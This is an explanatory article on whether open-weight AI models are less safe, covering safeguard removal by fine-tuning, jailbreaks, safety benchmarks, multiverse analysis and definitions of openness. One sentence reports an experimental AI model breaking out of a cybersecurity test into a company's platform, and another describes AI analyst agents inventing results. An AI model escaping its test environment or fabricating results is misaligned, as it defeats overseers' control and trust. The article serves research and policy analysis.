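# Are open-weight AI models less safe? How the answer depends on analytic choices

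## What does "open-weight models are less safe" mean?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. The debate about their safety is mostly about large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers of both kinds of model take steps to stop people from using them to make weapons, break into computers or defraud strangers. Researchers test whether those steps work less well for open-weight models, companies lobby over the question, and governments may have to settle it in law. But the question has several versions, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

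### Weights, and what a download permits

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that applies them. The program converts text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights in small steps until the predictions are good. This is the expensive part. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than a hundred experts, developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file of weights costs almost nothing by comparison.

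Anyone with a copy can run the model without asking the developer. The largest models need specialised hardware, but others fit on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential records to another company.

Anyone with a copy of the model can also fine-tune it, which means briefly training it further on a small set of chosen examples to shift its weights a little. People fine-tune open-weight models for minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. What it learns is stored in the same weights as everything else, so fine-tuning can also remove the refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank,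 cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

What the developer gives up is sight and recall. Nobody but the user sees what a downloaded model receives or produces. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but it does nothing about the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version and hope that people install it. Most open weights do come with a licence, and Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, sorts these into permissive ones and custom ones that add conditions, such as a list of forbidden uses. How much a forbidden use deters anyone is doubtful: Özcan and colleagues cite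 allegations that Chinese military users took up Meta's models although the licence ruled it out. (Many people call all such models "open source", a term whose proper use is in dispute, since most developers keep back the training data and much of the code.)

### How a closed model reaches its users

With a closed model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and users receive only the model's answers, so the provider can add several safeguards. If someone asks for a nerve agent recipe, a filter, often a smaller model, can scan the request before it reaches the main model. The main model can be trained to refuse, and a second filter can check its answer before the user sees it. Monitoring software can search weeks of requests from the same account for a pattern that no single message shows, and staff can then close the account. If a new trick gets past all these safeguards, the provider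 can change the filters for every user at once.

None of these safeguards is fully reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made their models harder to trick, but that people who try to get around the safeguards still succeed at a high rate, usually with a "jailbreak", a prompt worded so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. The difference between open and closed models is therefore one of degree and of who controls the safeguards. Of the safeguards just listed, only the refusal training comes with the weights, along with the effects of anything the developer kept out of the training data. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can add filters, but a person who downloads the model can run it without them.

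Safeguards can also block legitimate work. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face was investigating an attack by an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test and got into the company's platform. According to Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, the company first turned to commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. A model that refused every request would have a perfect record on dangerous ones but would be useless, so a measure of safety that ignores over-refusal can make a merely unhelpful model look safe.

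### What a safety test measures

Most published comparisons rest on a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, so that every model faces the same task. The procedure is simple in outline. Researchers write or collect some hundreds of harmful requests, in categories such as weapons, fraud, hate speech and malware. They send each one to each model and store the answers. Then a judge decides, answer by answer, whether the model carried out the request. The judge may be a person, a rule (does the reply contain "I can't help with that"?) or, very often, another language model with written instructions. The score is a proportion:

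harmful compliance rate = harmful requests carried out ÷ harmful requests sent

If a model carries out 60 of 400 harmful requests, its harmful compliance rate is 15%. With that many prompts, chance makes the rate uncertain by about three and a half percentage points either way, even if the judge never errs. Careful studies add a second set of prompts that only sound dangerous ("how do I kill a Python process?") and count refusals of these as over-refusals. To compare open-weight and closed models, researchers average the harmful compliance rates within each group. If the open-weight models average 15% and the closed ones 10%, the open-closed gap is five percentage points in favour of the closed group.

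The rate is less reliable than it looks. If an answer opens with a refusal but then explains the general principle, one judge will call it safe and another will call it unsafe. The rate also counts a recipe that wouldn't work the same as one that would. And it covers only answers, while a growing share of the danger comes from what a model can do once someone connects it to files and lets it run code. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions it is given.

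### Three claims in one sentence

"Open-weight models are less safe" can mean any of three claims, which need different evidence. The compliance claim is that open-weight models, as released, carry out more harmful requests than closed ones. A benchmark can test this directly. The removal claim is that users can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model. Testing it requires trying to remove them, by fine-tuning a model or altering its code, and then running the benchmark again. The added-harm claim is that publishing the weights leads to harm that would not have happened otherwise. A benchmark alone cannot establish this, because it requires a comparison with what people could already do without the release. The policy literature calls this comparison marginal risk.

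Three hypothetical examples show that some of these claims can be true while others are false. Each compares an open-weight model with a closed model that carries out 10% of the harmful requests on some benchmark.

Alder carries out 30% of the requests, and nearly all of those are for crude insults, which people can easily get without it. Its developer left dangerous chemistry and biology out of the training data, and no attempt at fine-tuning has restored that knowledge or weakened the model's other refusals. For Alder, the compliance claim is true and the other two are false.

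Birch carries out only 5% of the benchmark's harmful requests, so by that measure it is the safer product. An afternoon of fine-tuning raises the figure to 95%. But an older model that thousands of people have already downloaded answers the same requests just as well, so Birch gives no one a new capability. Birch is therefore less safe only in the sense that its safeguards can be removed.

Cedar also carries out 5%, and every attempt to remove its refusals fails. A fraud ring still uses it, on rented computers, to write a hundred thousand polite payment reminders in faultless Danish, which earlier downloadable models wrote too clumsily. Each request is harmless on its own, so Cedar doesn't refuse it. The provider of a closed model would have noticed the volume and shut the account. Releasing Cedar openly has therefore added harm, even though the other two claims are false.

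Cedar is the least familiar case and probably the most instructive, since it shows that a model can behave impeccably on a test and still be more dangerous because no one monitors its use. Real models are less clear-cut, and the claims tend to support one another. For example, a model is more likely to add harm if anyone can remove its refusals than if no one can. But inferring one claim from another requires its own evidence. Bengio and colleagues give a reason for caution about inferring harm from removable safeguards, noting that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them. The worry is a small number of highly motivated people, and an average over prompts does not describe them.

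The claims also call for different remedies. If only the compliance claim were true, developers of open-weight models could fix the problem with better refusal training, and there would be little reason to restrict downloads. If the removal claim is true, testing the model as released is not enough, and testers would also have to examine modified versions before the weights are published. An argument for withholding weights altogether has to show that releasing them adds harm.

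### Open-weight models in late 2026

The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from China. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first among open-weight models on 3 December 2026, about three months behind the best closed models on a general index of ability. Amazon's Ergo ranked first among the American open-weight models, about six months behind. Lambert's timeline of key releases starts in 2023 with Meta's LLaMA and the French company Mistral, but from January 2025 to August 2026 every entry is Chinese (from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax) except gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

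People use these models heavily. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's use, and Mozilla is a long-standing advocate of openness, so the ranking is better evidence that open-weight models are popular among developers who compare models than that they account for most use overall. Use was more even in Mozilla's survey of developers, where 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The open models reached finished products less often.

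In the United States, this popularity has made a technical question political. In July 2026, speculation grew that the Trump administration would restrict open models on national security grounds and to slow the spread of Chinese ones. Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies responded in a public letter, asking the government to build up an American open ecosystem instead of banning anything (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). OpenAI and Google signed within days, while Anthropic, which had released no open-weight models, had not signed by the end of the month, according to Masnick (2026), a critic of the company's position.

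No general ban followed. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). By mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, including bans on government purchases. Lobbying continued into December, when a software trade group asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing their lower costs, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

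The two sides often rely on different claims. Those who want limits stress that safeguards can be removed and that released weights can't be recalled. Their opponents seldom deny this. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued to Hall that once capable models are freely available, holding back American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. He also objected to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies. His first argument is against the claim of added harm, and it would stand even if every open-weight model failed every safety test. Hedlin sees the Chinese lead as a reason for the United States to develop safer open-weight models of its own, which assumes that a developer's choices still affect safety after a model is downloaded.

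Even on the compliance claim, published comparisons disagree about which group of models is safer. Much of the disagreement comes from choices that researchers make before they have a result: which models count as open, which ones to test and in what condition, what to measure, and who judges the answers.

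## How do multiverse and specification-curve analyses work?

Every published comparison rests on dozens of small decisions about which records to drop, how to count a missing answer, what to hold constant and which statistical model to fit. Several options are often equally easy to defend, yet a paper usually reports the result of only one combination. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths". Even an honest researcher who runs a single analysis may have chosen it after looking at the data, and might have chosen another if the data had looked different. The usual calculation of how often chance alone would produce such a result is then invalid, because it assumes that the researcher fixed the analysis beforehand. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, use the phrase to describe ordinary research done without a registered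 plan, including their own, not to allege misconduct.

### One dataset, 29 teams

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published an experiment in which 29 research teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not (recounted in Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In a later project, 73 teams analysed a single question about immigration policy, and their estimates also varied substantially.

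Some of the disagreement arose because the question was ambiguous. "More likely" can refer to a difference in probabilities or a ratio of odds, for all players or for players who are otherwise alike. The exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate is called its estimand. When Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the soccer experiment in 2021, they kept only the analyses that plausibly shared an estimand, and the spread of results shrank greatly, according to Rohrer and colleagues.

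A vague question explains only part of the variation. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance and gave three datasets, including the soccer one, to AI agents built on four language models. Each agent cleaned the data, chose a model and wrote a report without human involvement. Results still varied widely over 4,946 runs. A second AI system read the transcripts and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results, but even the valid runs disagreed about the direction of the effect on a dataset about television news and political views. When the prompt openly encouraged the agents to hunt for support, they endorsed the hypothesis more often than when the prompt called it implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Each run had a limit of one hour, so anyone who wants a particular answer can now quickly get a respectable-looking analysis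 that supports it.

### Listing, pruning and combining the choices

Recruiting dozens of human teams takes months or years. In a multiverse analysis, one researcher computes the result under every defensible combination of choices and reports all of them. Sara Steegen, Gelman and two colleagues introduced the name in 2016. They reanalyzed data from a 2013 study that claimed women's fertility and relationship status together influenced their political attitudes. They listed the ways the original authors had processed such data across their publications. They then reran the analysis under each of the 120 to 210 possible combinations. Rohrer and colleagues describe the exercise as a post-mortem on a single study.

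Specification-curve analysis, which Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published in 2020, is a form of multiverse analysis with a particular plot and a joint statistical test. They used it on a much-discussed finding that hurricanes with feminine names did more damage than those with masculine names. As Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, the finding did not hold up under other reasonable analytic choices.

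A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. A researcher has the answers of eight models, four open-weight and four closed, to some hundreds of harmful requests, and wants to know the open-closed gap. She begins by listing her choices. She could use plain requests, requests disguised as fiction, or both together. Her judge could be a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, or a language model. And she could summarise each group by the mean or the median of its models' harmful compliance rates. With K choices, and m₁ options for the first, m₂ for the second and so on, the number of combinations is

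N = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_K

which here is 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. The number grows quickly, and some published multiverses contain billions of specifications. When there are too many to compute, researchers can draw a random sample.

Next, the researcher drops the specifications she could not defend. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for several disciplines, suggests asking whether a specification would survive peer review if it were the only one in the paper. The test applies to whole combinations, since two reasonable options can be unreasonable together. The refusal-phrase rule may be adequate for plain requests. But a model that declines to write a scene about a bomb-maker often steers the story elsewhere without using a refusal phrase, and the rule would count that as compliance. So she removes the four specifications that apply the rule to disguised or pooled requests,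 notes her reason, and keeps the other eight.

She then computes the gap under each specification s that remains:

g(s) = harmful compliance of the open-weight group under s − harmful compliance of the closed group under s

A positive number means that the closed group scored safer. Sorted by size, her results look like this:

| Rank | Requests | Judge | Group summary | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
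| 1 | plain | phrase rule | median | −1 |
| 2 | plain | phrase rule | mean | 2 |
| 3 | plain | language model | median | 3 |
| 4 | plain | language model | mean | 4 |
| 5 | pooled | language model | median | 4 |
| 6 | pooled | language model | mean | 6 |
| 7 | disguised | language model | median | 7 |
| 8 | disguised | language model | mean | 11 |

A specification curve plots the gaps in this table as dots, ordered from smallest to largest, each with a bar for its statistical uncertainty. A grid underneath shows which analytic options produced each gap. The curve's summary statistics are the median gap (4 points), the range (−1 to 11 points) and the number of positive gaps (seven of eight).

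The grid is often more useful than the summaries because it shows which choices change the result. With the language model as judge, the gap averages 3.5 points on plain requests and 9 on disguised ones. The mean always gives a larger gap than the median, which suggests that one or two very compliant open-weight models are raising their group's average. Without doing anything wrong, one researcher could have published only row 8 and reported a large gap, while another could have published only row 1 and reported a tiny gap in the opposite direction.

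Real multiverse analyses don't always undermine the original finding. Linde and colleagues reran a study that found news outlets cover China more if their country trades more with it. They varied six decisions, including the search words and the statistical model, which gave 144 combinations. Every estimate was positive, like the original, though some were too uncertain to rule out zero.

### Testing the whole curve at once

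Seven of the eight gaps are positive, but they aren't seven independent confirmations, because all eight rows come from the same eight models and some rows share most of their answers. If the open-weight models in the sample happen to be unusually compliant, that raises the estimate in every row. The joint test therefore treats the curve as a single result. As Short and colleagues describe it, Simonsohn and his co-authors test whether a summary of the curve, such as its median or the share of estimates on one side, is more extreme than expected if the true effect were zero in every specification.

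To find out what to expect, the researcher can shuffle the group labels. If openness made no difference, the words "open" and "closed" would be arbitrary tags, and any other way of handing out four of each would be as good as the real one. So she leaves all the answers as they are, reassigns the tags, recomputes all eight gaps and notes their median. Then she does it again with another assignment. Because each shuffle reuses the same answers and the same eight specifications, the overlap between rows affects the shuffled medians in the same way as the real one. The p-value is a proportion:

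p = labellings whose median gap is at least as large as the real one ÷ all labellings

There are 70 ways to choose four models out of eight. If the real labelling gives the largest median, p is 1/70, or about 1.4%, which most journals would accept as significant. With more models, there are too many labellings to test them all, so researchers draw hundreds or thousands at random.

This calculation is flawed if some models come from the same developer. Suppose the eight models come from four developers with two each, and two of the developers release their weights. A developer's models usually resemble each other because they share training data and a policy on what to refuse. If one closed developer happens to be strict, both of its models score well, so the same chance event is counted twice. Shuffling the models one at a time often puts one of these two models in each group, where their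 effects on the gap cancel out. The shuffled gaps are then too small, which makes the real gap, calculated with each pair kept together, look more unusual than it is.

Shuffling tags among developers instead of models fixes this by ensuring that both models from a developer always carry the same tag. With two developers of each kind, only six labellings are possible. Even if the real labelling gives the largest median, p cannot be lower than 1/6, or about 17%, so the eight models that seemed to give strong evidence of a gap now give almost none. Adding a third and fourth model from each developer would not increase the number of labellings, but having ten developers, five of each kind, would raise it to 252. Developers that release both kinds of model, as OpenAI does, need separate handling, for example by shuffling tags only among their own models.

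A small p-value is evidence only against chance as the explanation for the gap. If the open-weight models in a sample are older than the closed ones, the age difference could produce the whole gap, and shuffling would not reveal this. Rohrer and colleagues mention another doubt, about whether anybody cares about the hypothesis being tested. Rejecting it means that the gap is nonzero in at least one specification, but does not show which specifications have a real gap or whether the gap is large enough to matter.

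### Objections and replies

The specifications in a multiverse should all estimate the same quantity. If some estimate a different one, the spread between them doesn't measure uncertainty about either. Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad made this criticism in 2021, mainly about control variables. For example, a safety gap adjusted for release date compares open-weight models with closed models of the same age, while an unadjusted gap compares the two groups overall, whatever the reason for the difference. These are different estimands, and the median of the two results estimates neither. Auspurg made the same criticism in 2025 of a political-science multiverse with strikingly unstable results. Once she had settled on a clear estimand, many of its statistical models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the instability.

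The usual reply is to run a separate multiverse for each question. Del Giudice and Gangestad propose sorting alternatives into those that are interchangeable, those that are not, and those about which the researcher is unsure. Short and colleagues include this sorting in their procedure as an optional step after removing the indefensible specifications. The invented table above would probably have to be split, because plain requests test how a model responds to a careless user, while disguised ones test how it responds to a determined one. Two curves would therefore be less misleading than one. Rohrer and colleagues do allow a mixture of questions when the aim is to criticise a literature in which researchers switch between them without noticing, but that doesn't justify using the median of the mixture as an estimate.

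Weak specifications cause a different problem, since enough of them can bury a real effect. Suppose a judge catches 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, with the same error rates for both groups of models. The gap it measures is then

measured gap = (0.70 − 0.20) × true gap

so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 5. A multiverse with three judges like that and one good one would have a median close to 5, and it would look reassuringly stable. Something similar may lie behind a dispute over teenagers and screens. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran a specification-curve analysis on three large surveys and concluded that any link between digital technology and well-being is small. Jean Twenge and colleagues analysed the same surveys with a curve of their own, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association.

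Researchers can answer this objection by setting a minimum standard of accuracy and dropping whatever falls below it. They should not choose by effect size, because a biased measure can produce a large effect as easily as a good one. This pruning still leaves room for judgement, and Rohrer and colleagues fear that every researcher will end up with a personal multiverse. Registering the list of specifications before seeing any results limits cheating, but it can't settle disagreements about what the list should include.

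The share of specifications with positive or significant results is also easy to misread. Seven positive results out of eight do not mean there is an 88% chance that open-weight models are less safe, because the share depends on how finely the researcher divided up her options. If she had included three near-identical lists of refusal phrases instead of one, nine of twelve specifications would be positive, and the share would drop to 75% although she had learned nothing new. Rohrer and colleagues borrow the term "illusion of probability" for this mistake. Methodologists instead recommend treating every result from a justified specification as possible, however rarely it occurs. By that standard, the example supports only the conclusion that the gap could be anything from slightly negative to 11 points. Rohrer and colleagues concede that few readers or authors find such a modest conclusion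 attractive.

### Six models and 60,112 answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied these methods to AI safety tests. It tested whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools or divides up its work. The study covered six models, both open-weight and closed: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered the same items directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored evaluations in the paper's October 2026 version.

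The items came from four benchmarks, covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and refusal, with over-refusal counted as a failure. Only 125 of the 2,617 items are requests that a model should refuse, so the study is better evidence about how fragile safety scores are than about misuse. Gringras also did not set out to compare open-weight models with closed ones.

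Two of the scaffolds, a loop that lets the model use simple tools and a second copy of the model acting as critic, each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the answers. It lowered the share from 75.9% to 68.6%.

Gringras checked these results with a specification curve that combined three choices, giving 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. He used all the benchmarks, left out sycophancy, or left out the refusal test. He included all six models, dropped Opus, or dropped DeepSeek. He also either excluded answers that his software could not read or counted them as unsafe. For each specification, he calculated an odds ratio by dividing the odds of a safe answer with the scaffold by the odds without it. A value below 1 means the scaffold made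 answers less safe. For map-reduce, the odds ratio ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, with a median of 0.62, and all 18 estimates were significant. A broader, exploratory curve varied nine choices across 384 specifications. Of the 256 that included map-reduce, 249 had an odds ratio below 1.

The result for map-reduce is very stable. The critic scaffold better shows why the method is useful, because the two analyses of it disagree. The scaffold made answers slightly less safe in the main analysis, but Gringras reports a significant improvement in 74.2% of the exploratory specifications.

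Gringras did less than he had planned. His registered plan listed 29 choices, 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and 500 shuffles for a joint test, but the finished paper has only the two smaller curves and no joint test. The paper also shows why counting significant results can be misleading. The first version of the 18-specification plot did not account for the same test items recurring across models and scaffolds. When Gringras corrected this, none of the 54 estimates (18 for each scaffold) changed, but 13 of them went from not significant to significant.

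A specification curve also cannot reveal an error that nobody thought to include among the choices. In a side experiment with commercial scaffolding software, Gringras found a 48-point difference between two products. The scoring script searched for a single capital letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question and counted the pronoun "I" as one. Correcting the script cut the difference to 15 points. He found the error by reading the raw answers, and notes that the specification curve had not revealed it.

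To see which choices mattered most, he divided up the variance, the total variation between safe and unsafe answers. The benchmark accounted for 15.1% of it and the scaffold for 0.5%. Most of the rest was variation from one answer to another within the same model, benchmark and scaffold. Much of the 15.1% reflects how hard the benchmarks are. Models gave the safe answer 90.8% of the time on the bias test and 33.8% of the time on the sycophancy test. A harder test lowers every model's score but may not change how they rank. Two smaller figures are more useful for comparing models. Differences between models that hold across benchmarks accounted for 1.5% of the variance and differences that depend on the benchmark for 1.9%, so which model looks safer depends at least as much on the test as on the model.

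The figure for scaffolds is small because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8, while the average over the five models with usable data barely changed.

The format of the answer mattered too. Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in two forms, once with options to choose from and once without. Removing the options raised the safety score by 4.8 points on the bias test, 5.7 on misconceptions and 19.6 on sycophancy, which is the source of his summary figure of about 5 to 20 points. On a test of general knowledge it lowered the score by 9.2 points. It could also change the ranking. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model when it had options to choose from, and Opus was the least sycophantic without them. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged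 the open ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. (Gringras found separately that a change of scoring rule could reverse a result.)

All this bears on whether an overall safety score means anything. Gringras estimated a reliability coefficient, G, which runs from 0 to 1:

G = variance from lasting differences between models ÷ (that variance + variance from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds)

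If G is near 1, a model that scores well overall would probably also score well on a new set of similar benchmarks and scaffolds. If G is near 0, the overall ranking depends on which benchmarks and scaffolds happened to be chosen. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an account of the study posted in early 2026, reported a G of 0.000 (interval 0 to 0.752) and called separate reporting of each benchmark "a mathematical necessity". In the October revision, G is 0.251 (interval 0 to 0.879).

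G changed because of data exclusions. Gringras found, among other problems, that 2,000 sycophancy answers recorded under Gemini 3 Pro had come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. He removed 2,696 records in all and left Gemini out of the main reliability estimate. On the data before exclusions, G is still zero. Without the sycophancy benchmark, it is 0.58. Other numbers also changed between versions. The benchmark's share of the variance had been 19.3%, and the format gap on the bias test had been 16.2 points instead of 4.8. The revised paper is rightly more cautious than the post, because five models are too few to show whether an overall safety score is worthless or quite dependable.

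## Does the answer depend on what counts as open?

To compute an open-closed gap, a researcher has to classify every model as open or closed. Most papers do this in a single sentence. Claude is clearly closed, and almost everyone would call Llama open. But the available definitions of openness were written for purposes that have little to do with misuse, and a fair number of models are open under one definition and closed under another.

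### Definitions written for other purposes

The simplest definition counts a model as open-weight if anyone can download its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition because it is about whether scientists can repeat experiments. It requires that the model also come with its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments), a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input.

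The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves open-source software licences, has a much stricter definition of "open source AI". The developer must publish the weights, all the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it can't legally share. Everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, Pythia, OLMo, T5 and two other models passed when volunteers tested the definition. BLOOM and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, although anyone can download all four.

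Because the definition requires that people be free to use a system "for any purpose", a developer that publishes everything but forbids weapons work in its licence has not released open-source AI. The Initiative treats responsible use as a separate issue, which is reasonable for a licensing body but makes its category a poor way to sort models by danger.

The European Union's AI Act also defines openness, because it exempts some open models from paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers of open general-purpose models need not draw up technical documentation or supply information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a model must have a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and its weights, architecture and usage information must be public. Developers must publish a summary of the training data, but not the data itself.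 According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Commission guidance rules out licences limited to research or non-commercial use, and licences that require a further agreement once a product exceeds a set number of active users. Meta's Llama licences have such a threshold, at 700 million monthly users.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a class the Act ties to training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. So a researcher who used the legal category would exclude many of the most capable downloadable models from the open group, and the safety debate is mainly about those models.

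| Model | Can anyone download the weights? | Open Source Initiative's definition | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Pythia | yes | meets it | would probably qualify |
| Mixtral | yes | fails | would probably qualify |
| Llama 2 | yes | fails | fails on its licence |
| Kimi K3 | yes | fails on its licence | would probably fail on its licence |
| Claude, Gemini | no | fails | fails |

The entry for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is based on a clause quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The clause requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than 20 million dollars in a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently writes "open weight", not "open source".

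A strict definition of openness can exclude every open-weight model in a study. All three in Gringras's scaffolding study would fail the Open Source Initiative's test. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2 would fail because of their licences, and DeepSeek V3.2 because its training data is undisclosed. A study using this definition would have to replace them with models like OLMo, which come from research institutes and tend to be less capable. The safety gap it measured would then reflect the models' origin in research institutes as much as their openness.

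For the removal and added-harm claims, the download test is the right one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the line at the same point, because that is where the developer loses control of the model. Publishing the training data as well gives up hardly any more control. The compliance claim depends less on the definition. Releasing a model's weights doesn't make it more likely to explain how to launder money, so if open-weight models do comply more often as released, the cause must be how their developers trained them or how researchers tested them.

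### Scales of openness

Many writers reject a simple division between open and closed models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) reports the work of more than forty researchers and practitioners who met at Columbia University. It sorts earlier proposals by whether they treat openness as a binary, a gradient or a numerical score. It then describes the parts that a developer can release separately: datasets, code and several sorts of weights, each with its own licence and documentation. Zhang describes a spectrum from systems that only a company's staff can use, through hosted access, to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code.

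A researcher could score openness on a scale and plot each model's harmful compliance rate against its score, instead of comparing the averages of two groups. A scale records more than a yes or no, but the results depend on how its points are spaced. Suppose a model scores 2 out of 10 if outsiders can only chat with it, 4 if programs can call it, 6 if outsiders can download the weights and 10 if they get the data and code as well. A straight line fitted to these scores treats the last step as twice as important as the step from 4 to 6, though the last step hardly matters for misuse. If harm rises only when the weights become downloadable, the line will understate that rise and wrongly show harm rising at the other steps. Zhang acknowledges that the binary is reductive but keeps it because developers face a concrete decision about whether to publish the weights. A researcher who wants more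 detail can add the licence and the published data as separate columns, which avoids having to decide how many points a dataset is worth.

### Models that fit badly

**Research-only licences.** Some developers publish weights but permit only research or non-commercial use. A bank's lawyers will treat these models as unavailable. Özcan and colleagues consider access to the weights the more pressing concern because the licence terms are hard to enforce, so a study of misuse should count these models as open. A study of benefits, or of how many businesses depend on open models, might count them as closed.

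Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run it on their own machines because of the cost, and seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter when Willison wrote about the release. Most people, including most safety researchers, will therefore use it through a host. A host may filter requests, insert its own instructions ahead of the user's, or run a compressed copy of the weights. The model is open-weight wherever it runs, but a test through a host measures that host's service, so the harmful compliance rate for Kimi K3 can differ between hosts. A study has to name the host it used and ideally repeat some of the requests on a private copy.

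**Closed models with paid fine-tuning.** OpenAI and others have let customers pay to fine-tune closed models. The customer uploads examples, and the company uses them to adjust a private copy of the model, which it runs on its own computers. This gives outsiders some of the control they would have over a downloaded model, but the company can inspect the examples, refuse the job, and keep the other safeguards of a closed service, so these models belong in the closed group. But a researcher testing the removal claim can't assume that closed models are unmodifiable, and should record which ones offered paid fine-tuning at the time.

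**Developers with both open and closed models.** OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss but not those of its main GPT models, so the label "open" or "closed" has to apply to each model rather than to the company. Comparing gpt-oss with a closed OpenAI model of the same date and similar ability also holds much of the company's refusal policy constant, which no comparison between Meta and Anthropic can do. But companies choose which weights to release, and if a company releases only those it considers harmless, the comparison will make open-weight models look safer than they generally are.

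**Models that change class.** Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its apps and its API, the interface that lets other programs call a model, on 23 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they had been released. The model was therefore closed for twelve days, although Moonshot's announcement called it open-weight, as did Constantin's news report, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), published the same day as the announcement, more accurately described the model as "not yet open weights". Kimi K3 had followed the same pattern in July. According to Interconnected, it debuted on Moonshot's own platform on 16 July, and its weights were released later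 that month.

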